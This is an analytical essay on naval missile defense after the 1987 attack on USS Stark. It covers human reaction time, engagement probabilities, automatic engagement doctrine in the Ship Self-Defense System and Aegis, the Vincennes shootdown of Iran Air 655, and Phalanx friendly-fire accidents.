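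The 15 seconds is the least certain number in the argument. Prengaman and his co-authors give it as a typical value but cite no experiment, and it must depend on what the person has to decide. An operator who expects an attack and only has to confirm a target might need two or three seconds, while an officer who has to identify a new contact might need minutes. The 20 seconds is much firmer because it follows from the missile's speed and the distance to the horizon.

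### The same sum for Stark

An Exocet flies at about 600 knots, a third of the speed of the missile in that example. The table shows the seconds left before impact for both.

| Where the count starts | Exocet | Supersonic missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22.5 nautical miles, where the Iraqi pilot first fired | 135 | 45 |
| 10 miles, the radar horizon | 60 | 20 |
| 5 miles, where Phalanx locks on | 30 | 10 |
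| 2 miles, where Phalanx opens fire | 12 | 4 |
| 1 mile | 6 | 2 |

If Stark's watch had detected the first Exocet at the horizon and taken 15 seconds to decide, the missile would still have been 7.5 miles away, well beyond Phalanx's range. An operator who waited for Phalanx to lock on before starting to decide would have finished three seconds before impact. Against the supersonic missile, the same operator would still have been deciding when it hit. The argument from physics is therefore much stronger for supersonic missiles than for the ones that hit Stark.

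The watch also had time to act before the launch. According to the times in the U.S. Navy investigation, a little over four minutes passed between the jet's turn toward the ship and the first hit. Arming the chaff launchers, switching Phalanx out of standby and turning the ship would probably each have taken less than a minute, and different people could have done them at the same time. Lieutenant Moncrief missed the first two minutes, but the remaining time was still enough to take these steps.

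A person therefore had time to ready the ship's defenses, but not to deliberate once a missile was within the gun's range. At two miles, the missile was 12 seconds from impact, and the gun needed all of that time to engage it.

Stark also shows that a crew that isn't ready can need far more than 15 seconds. That estimate covers a decision by people whose equipment is already manned and switched on. After Moncrief noticed the turn, his watch spent about two minutes on preparations and radio warnings without firing anything.

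Rules can also use up time. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes training under rules that required a crew to confirm that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In a sea as narrow as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft is often close enough to fire before it leaves that airspace. Inexperienced students often handled this badly. The parts of Stark's rules that the Navy has released contain no such condition, but a crew bound by one could act promptly and still warn the aircraft too late.

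### How delay removes shots

Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, defines reaction time as the time from detecting a missile to launching a weapon at it. A long reaction time means the weapon meets the missile close to the ship, where the wreckage can still do damage. It also leaves less time to fire again if the first weapon misses.

Suppose a ship's defensive missiles are as fast as the supersonic attacker, so they meet it halfway. The crew needs two seconds to see whether a shot worked and fire again, and the missiles are useless within one mile of the ship. If the first shot leaves 4 seconds after the attacker crosses the horizon, the attacker is 8 miles away and the missile meets it at 4 miles. A second shot leaves when the attacker is 3 miles away and meets it at 1.5 miles, which leaves no time for a third. If the first shot leaves after 15 seconds, it meets the attacker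 at 1.25 miles and there is no time for a second. The 11-second delay therefore reduces the number of shots from two to one. Firing two missiles together would partly make up for this, but would use ammunition faster.

Prengaman and colleagues use two formulas to show what a lost shot is worth. The first is for a single attacking missile:

P_def = 1 − (1 − P_e)^M

P_e is the probability that one engagement, such as one shot, defeats the missile, and M is the number of engagements the ship has time for. The probability that one engagement fails is 1 − P_e, and the probability that all M fail is (1 − P_e)^M. P_def, the probability that at least one succeeds, is therefore 1 − (1 − P_e)^M.

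The second formula is for a raid of N missiles:

P_RA = (P_def)^N

P_RA, the "probability of raid annihilation", is the chance that the ship stops every missile. The Navy uses this strict standard because a single hit can be disastrous. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994), a naval officer's thesis on missile attacks since 1967, found that an average of only 1.2 hits put a ship out of action.

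Stark faced two missiles. If each shot has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target, firing one shot at each missile gives a 49 percent chance of stopping both (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The table shows the chances with more shots and a larger raid.

| Shots at each missile (M) | Chance of stopping one missile | Chance of stopping both of two | Chance of stopping all of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
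| 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In the example above, if the ship can engage two attackers at once, the slower decision triples its risk of being hit by at least one of them, from 17 to 51 percent.

The formulas also show why designers care about saving seconds. To meet reasonable goals for a whole raid, a ship typically needs a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each missile. If it has time for only one shot, the weapon must work 99.5 percent of the time, which Prengaman and his co-authors consider impractical. With two shots, 93 percent is enough, and with three, 83 percent. They therefore want time for about three shots at each missile.

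Some of these engagements can use decoys instead of shots. A chaff cloud can draw away both missiles at once. If each missile has a 60 percent chance of following the decoy, the decoy alone gives the ship a 36 percent chance of escaping both. Then firing two defensive missiles raises that chance to 88 percent, compared with 49 percent without the decoy.

### Where the formulas are too optimistic

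Both formulas assume that P_e is the same for every shot and that the shots are independent, meaning one failure doesn't make the next more likely. But real shots often share a weakness. If jamming misleads the radar, it spoils every shot the radar guides. If Stark's Phalanx could not point at the missiles because they came in over the bow, firing more bursts would not have helped.

If all the shots at a missile succeed or fail together, firing three is no better than firing one, and the chance of stopping both missiles stays at 0.49. In a milder case, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a fault that disables the whole defense, while each shot still has a 70 percent chance overall. Three shots at each missile then give a 0.88 chance of stopping both, rather than 0.95, and more shots cannot raise it above 0.90. Prengaman and his co-authors recommend combining different kinds of weapons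 and sensors for this reason. They estimate that a single radar near a coast does its job about 95 percent of the time, which is too low, so the ship needs at least two sensors that fail for different reasons.

Requiring a person to approve every shot is another weakness that all the shots share. If the watch officer doesn't recognize the attack, the ship fires nothing. On Stark, M was zero, so P_def was zero no matter how good the weapons were. Automatic fire removes this weakness but adds another, because a computer that classifies a real missile as harmless also withholds every shot. The computer can also fire at something that isn't a threat, and these formulas don't include such false engagements.

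### What happened to ships that did not defend themselves

Schulte measured the harm from not defending a ship by sorting attacked ships into three groups: those with no defenses, those that had defenses but didn't use them because of surprise, inattention or broken equipment, and those that fought back. Stark fits the second group.

| Type of target | Share of missiles that hit, 1967 to early 1990s | Share that hit after 1982 |
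| --- | --- | --- |
| No defenses | 91% | 98% |
| Defenses not used | 68% | 63% |
| Defenses used | 26% | 45% |

Ships that used their defenses were hit much less often, but the defenses may not explain the whole difference. The crews that used them were alert, and many faced poor missiles. In two battles in October 1973, Syrian and Egyptian boats fired 24 Styx missiles at Israeli boats and hit none. The Styx was an early Soviet missile that was not designed to hit targets that small. After 1982, the gap in hit rates between ships that used their defenses and those that didn't shrinks to 18 percentage points, based on few cases.

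Jamming and decoys such as chaff defeated every missile that crews used them against, while Schulte could confirm only one case of a ship shooting down a missile. Schulte attributes the poor record of guns and defensive missiles to crews mostly firing them manually. That explanation supports automatic fire, but the record contained too little automatic fire for a comparison, and it more directly supports using chaff early.

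The Center for Maritime Strategy has extended these categories to later attacks. It found no hits on ships that defended themselves, either between 2006 and 2023 or in the Red Sea after the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking shipping there in November 2023. In the earlier period, missiles hit every ship that had defenses but didn't use them. But most of the Houthis' missiles were old designs or homemade, and in the Red Sea even ships with no defenses were hit only 2 to 5 percent of the time. The center considers the data too thin for firm conclusions.

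### How officers decide under pressure

The best evidence on human decision-making comes from a Navy research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, traces the program to both the Stark attack and the Vincennes shootdown. The program therefore had to deal with crews firing too late as well as firing at the wrong target.

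*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports on ten teams in a simulated combat information center, modeled on that of a cruiser with Aegis, the Navy's most advanced radar and combat system. Each team worked through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, in which aircraft of uncertain nationality and intent approached and ignored warnings. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and varied in workload.

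Observers counted 148 errors. Slowness accounted for a quarter of them: 15 slow detections or responses, 12 delays in taking a contact under close control, and 10 late warnings. Only two warnings came too early. But the teams made more errors in keeping track of the situation. They lost the tactical picture 33 times, and 21 times nobody acted on a message from within the team. They also failed 11 times to use decoys or jamming and 9 times to respond as the rules of engagement required.

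This looks a lot like Stark, where a phone talker heard "missile inbound" and the warning went no further. In one scenario, a crew could have tested an aircraft's intentions by turning the ship to see whether the pilot turned to follow, but only one team did. A few teams locked a fire-control radar on to the aircraft, but mostly when they were about to shoot rather than to get the pilot's attention.

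Experienced officers usually decide by recognition. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis in which 87 percent of such officers' exchanges of information involved matching what they saw to something they had seen before. This is fast but depends on past experience, and Stark's watch had heard about hundreds of Iraqi flights that passed American ships harmlessly. Baseline tests also found that officers under time pressure tended to keep their first assessment of a contact even when new information contradicted it, as Moncrief's watch seems to have done.

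Morrison's team then tested whether better displays would help. Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with their usual screens and two with an added display, which showed a contact's recent movements, the reach of its weapons and the actions that were due. The display did not make decisions for them. With it, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and were significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or lock on to more aircraft. The sample was small and the designers were testing their own product, but the result suggests that a navy can shorten delays without automating the decision to fire.

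These experiments mostly concern minutes-long judgments about contacts that might be dangerous. They neither confirm nor refute the 15-second figure. They are more relevant to the four minutes after the Iraqi jet turned than to the last 12 seconds of an Exocet's flight.

### Faster missiles and larger raids

A ship's warning time depends on a missile's altitude as well as its speed, so a person has the least time to decide when the missile is both fast and low. At five times the speed of sound near sea level, a missile would cover 10 miles in about 11 seconds, less than the typical decision time. But missiles that fast usually spend most of their flight at high altitude, where radar can detect them from much farther away.

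Attack drones are slow, but many can arrive at once. A propeller-driven drone flying at roughly 100 knots takes six minutes to cover 10 miles, which gives an officer plenty of time to decide about one. If 20 arrive together, though, and one officer spends 15 seconds on each, the decisions take five minutes, not counting any about second shots. Even if the ship fires three shots at each drone and each shot has a 70 percent chance of hitting, it has only a 58 percent chance of stopping all 20.

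Some ways of saving time keep people in charge of the decision. Several officers can divide the incoming threats among themselves, or one officer can approve fire against a whole group of drones at once. Ousborne favored having operators set the rules for engagement in advance instead of reacting to each threat as it appears. This gives the officer more time to think, but the officer must decide without knowing exactly what will attack the ship.

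## Automatic engagement on American warships before and after Stark

American warships could already fire automatically when the Exocets hit Stark in May 1987. Stark's Phalanx had an automatic mode. The Aegis combat system had been at sea since 1983, and TWZ's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* describes it as highly automated from the start. The attack may have helped persuade the Navy to extend automatic fire to ships without Aegis, but the evidence for that is modest.

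### A program older than the attack

In November 1986, six months before the attack, Defense Secretary Weinberger invited NATO countries to work with the U.S. Navy on defending ships against missiles. Prengaman and colleagues begin their history of the Navy's later system with that invitation. From 1987 to 1991, engineers from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom worked with Americans on a design that combined several kinds of sensors with a short-range missile. The missile would operate under "automated rules of engagement defined by doctrine", meaning that people would write the conditions for firing beforehand and a computer would apply them.

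The countries never built the system together. In 1991 the Navy used the ideas in its own program, the Quick Reaction Combat Capability, which aimed to connect sensors and weapons it already owned or planned to buy. Engineers got a trial version ready in 20 months, according to Whitely, and tested it successfully in June 1993 on the amphibious ship USS Whidbey Island.

The trial version used an SPS-49 search radar, an SLQ-32 radar-warning receiver and the Phalanx gun's own radars. Stark had carried the same types of equipment, but its crew had to combine the information themselves, largely by talking to each other. A computer on Whidbey Island merged the measurements from these sensors and an infrared sensor into a single track for each target. It could then assign the target to Phalanx or the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range weapon that homes in on an attacking missile's heat and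 radar signals.

This became the Ship Self-Defense System. It first deployed on 3 October 1997 aboard USS Ashland, another amphibious ship, and the Navy was due to finish fitting it to all 12 ships of that type in December 2001. Norcutt (2001), in *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture*, explains that the Navy started with these ships because they land Marines on potentially hostile shores, where missiles are a particular danger, and because they had no computerized combat system for engineers to work around.

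The NATO study began before the attack on Stark, so the attack could not have prompted it. Most of the study took place afterward, though, so the attack could have influenced its conclusions or made it easier to pay for what followed.

### What the attack is known to have changed

Whitely, who worked on these systems at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped design them, makes the clearest case for Stark's influence. He lists the attack on Stark as one of three defining attacks, along with the sinkings of Eilat and the British ship Sheffield. He writes that Stark "showed the need for instant response, even though not at war".

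However, Whitely wrote this 14 years later and did not tie the attack to any particular decision or budget. He mentions a late-1980s study that gave the Navy a plan for investing in ship defense, but does not say what prompted it. His history is also imprecise about causes. He says the losses of Eilat and Sheffield stimulated both Phalanx and the Rolling Airframe Missile, but by his own timeline work on the missile started in 1974, eight years before Sheffield sank. He seems to be explaining why the problem mattered rather than recording who decided what. Prengaman and his co-authors, writing in the same issue, do not mention Stark.

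Congress responded directly to the attack by paying for firefighting equipment. After its hearings on Stark, it provided $64 million in emergency money for damage control across the fleet, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Was Ready* (1988). Ships received three times as many breathing devices and twice as many oxygen canisters as before. The Navy also bought fire-retardant clothing, cutting tools and thermal cameras for seeing through smoke. These purchases match what Stark's crew had run short of or needed that night.

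The Navy held the 1993 trial "at the direction of the Congress", according to *MK-1 Ship Self Defense System*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists. The page does not give Congress's reason. Some members may well have had Stark in mind, but that is a guess.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Attack on the Stark*, a short note from May 1988, says the attack led to "fundamental questioning" of the surface Navy's mission and force structure, which is a much broader subject than whether a person or a computer should fire.

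GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed ship defense in *Defense Acquisitions* (2000) and wrote that current missiles were faster, stealthier and lower-flying than the ones that hit Stark. It attributed the Navy's push for better defenses to the spread of such missiles and to the shift toward coastal operations after the Cold War.

GAO's account of the frigates casts doubt on the idea that the attack on Stark transformed ship defense. The table shows the Navy's 1998 ratings of how well different ships could defeat missiles expected by 2005, and the ratings it projected after planned improvements.

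| Ship type | Capability in 1998 | Projected capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis cruisers | Moderate to high | High |
| Aegis destroyers | Moderate | High |
| Dock landing ships, the first with the Ship Self-Defense System | Moderate | High |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft carriers | Low | Moderate to high |
| Frigates, including Stark's class | Low | Low |

Automatic engagement spread first to the ships that suited the new system rather than to those most like Stark. Eleven years after the attack, ships like Stark were still among the worst protected in the fleet, and the Navy's only planned improvement was a newer Phalanx for 12 of them. The Navy may have preferred to spend limited money on newer or more valuable ships, so this does not prove that it ignored the attack.

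### The aid that frigates received

Some frigates of Stark's class received a computer, known as RAIDS, that advised the crew but did not fire weapons itself. FAS's *AN/SYQ-17 Rapid Anti-Ship Cruise Missile Integrated Defense System* says that RAIDS showed missile threats and the state of the ship's close-range defenses on one display and recommended a response to each threat. By late 1998 the Navy had installed it on more than 20 destroyers and planned to install it on more than ten frigates.

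With certain settings, RAIDS could also change a track's identity from "Air Unknown" to "Air Unknown Assumed Enemy". It did this when an aircraft was heading straight for the ship and the radar-warning receiver was picking up the radar of a missile-carrying aircraft on the same bearing.

That description nearly fits the Iraqi jet, which a petty officer had marked "air unknown", in the two minutes before anyone noticed its turn toward Stark. A changed label on the screen might have drawn Lieutenant Moncrief's attention in time for him to arm the chaff and turn the ship. His watch's main failure was not recognizing a threat, so an aid like this would have addressed the problem more directly than a gun in automatic mode.

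Automatic identification would have carried its own risks. A harmless aircraft can be on the same bearing as an armed one, and an "enemy" label may make an officer more willing to shoot. FAS also reports that crews did not adequately understand how the ship's main combat computer could change a contact's identity without an operator's action.

FAS does not connect RAIDS with Stark.

### From a track to a shot

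An automatic engagement takes four steps. According to Norcutt, the Ship Self-Defense System carries them out with separate programs that exchange messages over the ship's network.

1. One program combines the sensors' measurements into a track and sends out its position and velocity.
2. A second program compares the track with other information, such as radar signals from the same direction, and sends out an identity.
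3. A third program checks the track against doctrine statements, the rules that the crew has loaded in advance.
4. If the track meets every condition in a statement, this program orders an engagement. Depending on the setting, the weapon then fires or an operator sees a recommendation to fire.

Each program broadcasts its results to every program that needs them and must keep working even if some information is missing. This prevents the kind of communication break that stopped the lookout's warning on Stark, although an officer can still overlook a warning on a screen.

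Prengaman and his co-authors print an example of a doctrine statement. The table gives its main conditions.

| Condition | Rolling Airframe Missile | Phalanx | Decoys and jamming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of track | Air | Air | Air |
| Identity threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar | Any sensor |
| Invalid replies to a coded friend-or-foe signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
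| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | None entered |
| Evidence required | Normal | "Sensitive" | Normal |
| Who starts the engagement | The computer | The computer | An operator |

The example leaves other conditions blank, including the target's altitude and how close it will pass to the ship. Operators can fill these in and assign different statements to different sectors around the ship. A crew could therefore allow automatic fire toward an enemy coast and require approval on the side where friendly aircraft fly.

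Suppose Stark had carried this system with this doctrine statement. The minimum speed would have excluded the Iraqi jet but not the Exocets, which would presumably have been classed as unknown when they first appeared. But the system could have fired only if a radar had tracked them, and it is uncertain whether Stark's search radar ever detected them. FAS notes that the system does not improve the performance of any individual sensor or weapon, so Phalanx would still have had its blind arc over the bow. The example doctrine statement also leaves decoys to an operator, so someone would still have had to approve their use.

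A friendly fighter flying at 550 knots with a faulty transponder could meet the same conditions.

### Who chooses the setting

Aegis settings range from manual to fully automatic. In manual mode, people order each engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares an engagement and a person approves it. In fully automatic mode, the system fires at any track that matches an active doctrine statement unless someone stops it. The Ship Self-Defense System has a similar range, and crews can limit it to advice, up to a "recommend engage" display, or let it fire guns and missiles, launch decoys and start jamming.

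The crew chooses the settings within the captain's orders. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for ships' technical documents, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust a combat system's automatic reactions. FAS's *Battle Orders*, a set of Navy training slides, tells captains to put in writing how much freedom the tactical action officer has to release weapons. The slides also recommend planning responses for a sudden shift from peace to combat. Stark's officers could have benefited from both the written instructions and the planned responses, because the captain and his watch disagreed about how ready the ship was supposed to be.

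A ship can also have a physical block on firing. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, describes a key on Aegis ships for the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is turned off, the ship's vertical missile launchers cannot fire, whatever the computer recommends.

Stopping an automatic shot once the system has started an engagement is much harder. Prengaman and his co-authors acknowledge that there may be "little or no time for intervention". A person needs about as long to reject a shot as to approve one, so against a supersonic missile the weapon would have to fire well before the operator had decided. People exercise most of their control earlier, when they write the doctrine statements and decide whether to switch them on.

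Naval writers judge these settings differently, as two fictional battles show. Whitely describes a group of amphibious ships whose officers loaded their doctrine earlier in the evening. When an aircraft launches missiles, the ships engage first with an operator's approval and then automatically, and every ship survives. Montgomery describes a destroyer near a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, set to wait for an operator's permission. Supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the alarm and destroy the ship.

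Both writers chose the outcome, so neither story is evidence that automatic fire works. But the two crews differ mainly in what they did before the attack, and Stark's watch also made mistakes at that stage.

### How designers limit false engagements

A false engagement can start when waves, land, jamming or a fault in combining sensor data makes a radar show a target where there is none. Prengaman and his co-authors wanted the system to have stronger evidence before it took more serious actions, so they set a limit on how often each action could happen by mistake.

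- The system may give operators a false initial alert, or wrongly point a fire-control radar, once in 24 hours.
- It may make a false recommendation to fire, launch decoys by mistake or make a false "quick-reaction" shot once in *x* hours. The value of *x* is classified.
- It may wrongly fire Phalanx automatically once in 10*x* hours.
- It may wrongly fire a defensive missile automatically once in 100*x* hours.

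The computer applies these limits by giving each track a quality score:

track quality = log₁₀(average hours between false tracks of this kind)

The SPS-49 radar produces a strong false track once every 24 hours on average, so a strong new track from it starts with a score of log₁₀(24), or 1.38. This single score rises each time any sensor detects the target again and falls each time a sensor should have detected it but did not. The system may take an action once the score reaches the threshold for that action.

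To see how much time this takes, suppose that *x* is 100 hours, that each new detection makes a false track ten times less likely, and that the radar sweeps past the target every five seconds. These numbers are only illustrative. The last column shows how far away a supersonic missile would be if the radar first detected it at 10 nautical miles.

| Action | Allowed false rate | Score needed | Further detections | Missile's distance |
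| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick-reaction shot | Once in 100 hours | 2 | 1 | 7.5 miles |
| Normal Phalanx engagement | Once in 1,000 hours | 3 | 2 | 5 miles |
| Normal missile engagement | Once in 10,000 hours | 4 | 3 | 2.5 miles |

With the strictest standard, the system would take 15 seconds to collect evidence, as long as a typical human decision takes. Automation saves time only if the sensors can confirm a target quickly. The system therefore automatically points a fire-control radar at any suspicious track whose score is too low. This radar measures the target far more often than a rotating search radar does, so the score rises very quickly.

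Officers who expect an attack can also choose the "Sensitive" setting, which allows fire on weaker evidence. With the same invented numbers, if 12 ships kept their missiles in automatic all the time, one of them would fire at nothing about once every five weeks at the normal setting and about three times a day at the Sensitive setting. The real rates may be far lower, but the ratio between them explains why a navy might accept the Sensitive setting for an hour of danger and refuse it for a six-month patrol.

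The scoring also has to account for conditions that change from place to place. During sea trials, a layer of air above the water trapped the radar beam, and echoes from several hundred miles away appeared close to the ship. The system measures how many false detections each sensor produces in each sector and requires more evidence from those producing many there, while other sensors can keep working at full speed. In those trials, it tracked and engaged two drones automatically despite the false echoes.

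All this deals with whether a target exists. A friendly fighter or an airliner is real and would earn an excellent score, so agreement between sensors cannot protect it. Prengaman and his co-authors treat such a target as a separate and "very serious" problem that depends on automatic identification. They do not publish a limit for how often the system may mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

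### What later tests found

In June 1997, Navy testers ran USS Ashland's system against 171 missile attacks simulated with aircraft and small drones. FAS reports that the system was effective against low-flying subsonic missiles that do not maneuver, a description that fits the Exocet fairly well. The crew fired no missiles or guns, because a damaged drone on a realistic course could have hit the ship. The evaluation therefore showed that the system could detect targets and order engagements in time, but did not test whether its weapons would have destroyed them. The Navy also planned to change the software so that operators would have to acknowledge conflicting information about a track's identity.

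Engineers then moved to the Self-Defense Test Ship, an old destroyer they could operate by remote control with nobody aboard. Prengaman and his co-authors report that the system performed exceptionally well there in fully automatic mode, using the Rolling Airframe Missile against supersonic targets. They had helped build the system, but live firing at supersonic targets is still better evidence than the 1997 evaluation.

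GAO was more critical of the fleet as a whole. Of the 150 ships that needed missile defenses, only 12 received equipment that measurably improved their defenses between 1996 and 1998, and all 12 were dock landing ships. The Navy estimated that the equipment would more than double those ships' ability to defeat the missiles expected through 2011, but give them little protection against later ones. GAO thought even this was optimistic. The Navy's models assumed perfect weather, as well as equipment that never broke down and crews that never made mistakes, two assumptions that would have been badly wrong for Stark.

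A test in April 2016 went much worse. The Navy had fitted the test ship with the same combat system as the amphibious assault ship America, including a newer version of the Ship Self-Defense System. According to *Ship Self-Defense (LHA(6))*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), the Evolved Seasparrow defensive missiles destroyed none of their targets. A fault in synchronizing clocks across the combat system also kept the ship from launching a full salvo. Testers also found problems in how the system handled sensor detections and the targets' radar signals.

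The synchronization fault shows a weakness of linking sensors and weapons. They can back each other up, but they also depend on the same clocks and software, so a single error can prevent several shots at once.

DOT&E concluded that ships like America had some ability to defend themselves against older missiles, but that their performance against newer ones was still unknown. The Navy had postponed the test by more than a year because it was concerned about poor performance. DOT&E called this reluctance "troubling" because it also left the causes of any problems unknown. The test is now a decade old, so it is weak evidence about the software ships carry today.

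### How often crews let the systems fire

Automatic engagement is now an established option on American warships. ARI's 2026 policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* lists Phalanx and Aegis among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The U.S. Navy also has SeaRAM, which puts Phalanx's radar on a launcher with 11 Rolling Airframe Missiles and can detect, evaluate, track and engage targets automatically. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, by CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, says that people supervise Aegis and Phalanx while these systems defend a ship automatically. It describes the risk to bystanders as relatively low when a ship at sea is defending itself against missiles and torpedoes.

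There appears to be no public count of the hours crews spend in automatic settings or the targets the systems have engaged without an order. Montgomery gives the most direct account of normal practice, writing that standard peacetime procedure is to run Aegis with an operator in the loop and the Fire Inhibit Switch key off. This passage is from a commentary on the invented battle, but it describes real habits, which Montgomery attributes to a Navy long used to restraint.

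If that is still the usual practice, a modern Aegis ship on a quiet patrol depends on its watch much as Stark did. Its sensors and computers warn the crew far better, but someone still has to recognize the danger in time to turn a key or activate a doctrine statement.

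## When air defenses fire at the wrong target

Less than fourteen months after the attack on Stark, the crew of another American warship in the Persian Gulf made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. Vincennes had Aegis, which a crew can set to fire automatically, but people made the decision to fire on Flight 655, and Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key.

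### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had better evidence than Sharp had on Stark. The computers aboard Vincennes had recorded the airliner's track second by second, and most of the operators' button presses. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares these records with what the crew remembered.

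| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending over the last 15 miles or so |
| Speed | Rising slowly to about 385 knots | Accelerating, to about 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Code 6760, in a mode that any aircraft can use | Code 1100, in a military mode that Iranian F-14 fighters had used |
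| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its center | Off the line that airliners normally followed |

The F-14 report probably began with a small mistake. An operator selected the airliner as it left the runway, but for about 90 seconds his equipment stayed set to receive identification signals from the airport instead of following the plane. A layer of air over the sea was carrying signals unusually far that morning, so he may have picked up a military aircraft parked at the same airfield. The military code appeared briefly and did not return, but by then people throughout the combat information center had heard "F-14".

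The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer who updated the air picture began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, or mixed up the two numbers. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit. Memory added to the confusion, as one man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner did not pass through until 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

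Rogers could not see the mistake on the large screen in front of him because altitude appeared only in small readouts on individual consoles. He relied on the air-defense officer beside him, who had such a readout but did not check it. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment around the room.

Sides, a frigate of Stark's class, was about 18 miles away and tracking the same plane. One man aboard judged it to be a pilgrim flight, and another decided it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Sides was not in a gunfight, which must have made it easier for the crew to assess the plane.

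Rogers was not reckless. He told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles, then waited because the aircraft was not using any radar his ship could detect. His crew sent repeated radio warnings, and he ordered a fire-control radar aimed at the plane. Stark's watch had been slow to take these steps, but radar locks and radio warnings work poorly on an airliner, which doesn't normally carry equipment to detect a radar lock. The warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were for, and the pilot, busy with his climb, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

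In the last minute, the ship's air-warfare coordinator pressed the wrong buttons several times, and the computer kept prompting him to select a weapon. Rogers turned the key seven minutes and five seconds after the radar first detected the plane, and the first missile launched 17 seconds later.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway at a silent, unidentified aircraft that was approaching. General Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Fogarty, whose view was closer to Crist's, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer system.

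This is a good argument for showing officers the data more clearly, but a weak one for letting Aegis fire on its own. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so people had to judge that themselves. The regional command had told ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A system that fired automatically based on that label could have shot down the same airliner even if all its data were accurate. With a minimum speed of 500 knots, like the one in the Ship Self-Defense System example, it would not have fired on the airliner.

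### How much Stark weighed on the crew

Fogarty listed sixteen things on which Rogers had primarily based his decision to fire, including "The Stark incident". He also named it as one of the human factors in the room. But Rogers gave investigators his own list of sixteen indicators, which did not mention Stark. His list included the F-14 report, the reported descent, the unanswered warnings and intelligence about an increased threat over the July 4th weekend.

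Stark's clearest influence was through the revised rules of engagement, whose new emphasis made it easier for Rogers to fire. The rules did not cause his crew to mistakenly report an F-14, and without that report he might have held his fire under the same rules.

The Navy reprimanded Brindel and ended his career. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon acknowledged several errors by Rogers's crew but concluded that he "did what his nation expected of him". Although the Navy punished Brindel for an unready ship and not simply for holding fire, another captain comparing the cases could easily conclude that shooting was safer for his career.

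Challenging aircraft early by radio is much safer than firing a missile, but near a busy airport it can still endanger passengers. American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. On 8 June the frigate Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as directed and nearly collided with another airliner.

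### Three accidents with Phalanx

Stark's captain had worried that an automatic Phalanx might shoot at friendly aircraft. Phalanx guns did hit the wrong thing in three accidents over the next decade, but only one of them clearly involved automatic fire.

On 11 October 1989 the amphibious ships Iwo Jima and El Paso were in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds from El Paso's Phalanx gun struck two sailors on Iwo Jima and killed one, the ship's navigator. It is unclear which mode the gun was in, so the accident is better evidence of the danger of stray rounds than of a machine choosing the wrong target.

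Automatic mode is known for an accident on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm, a large anti-ship missile, at a group of ships shelling an Iraqi-held island. The British destroyer Gloucester shot it down, while the battleship Missouri launched chaff. The frigate Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun malfunctioned and fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. All but one bounced off, and nobody was hurt.

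The cause of the malfunction is unknown. Chaff drifts slowly, so the gun's speed test should have rejected it. The accident also complicates the case for using chaff early, which otherwise looks like the safest remedy for a ship in Stark's position. Phalanx relies on radar, which chaff is designed to deceive. The rounds flew at least two nautical miles, more than twice the gun's effective range, so a captain has to consider the risk to ships well beyond that range.

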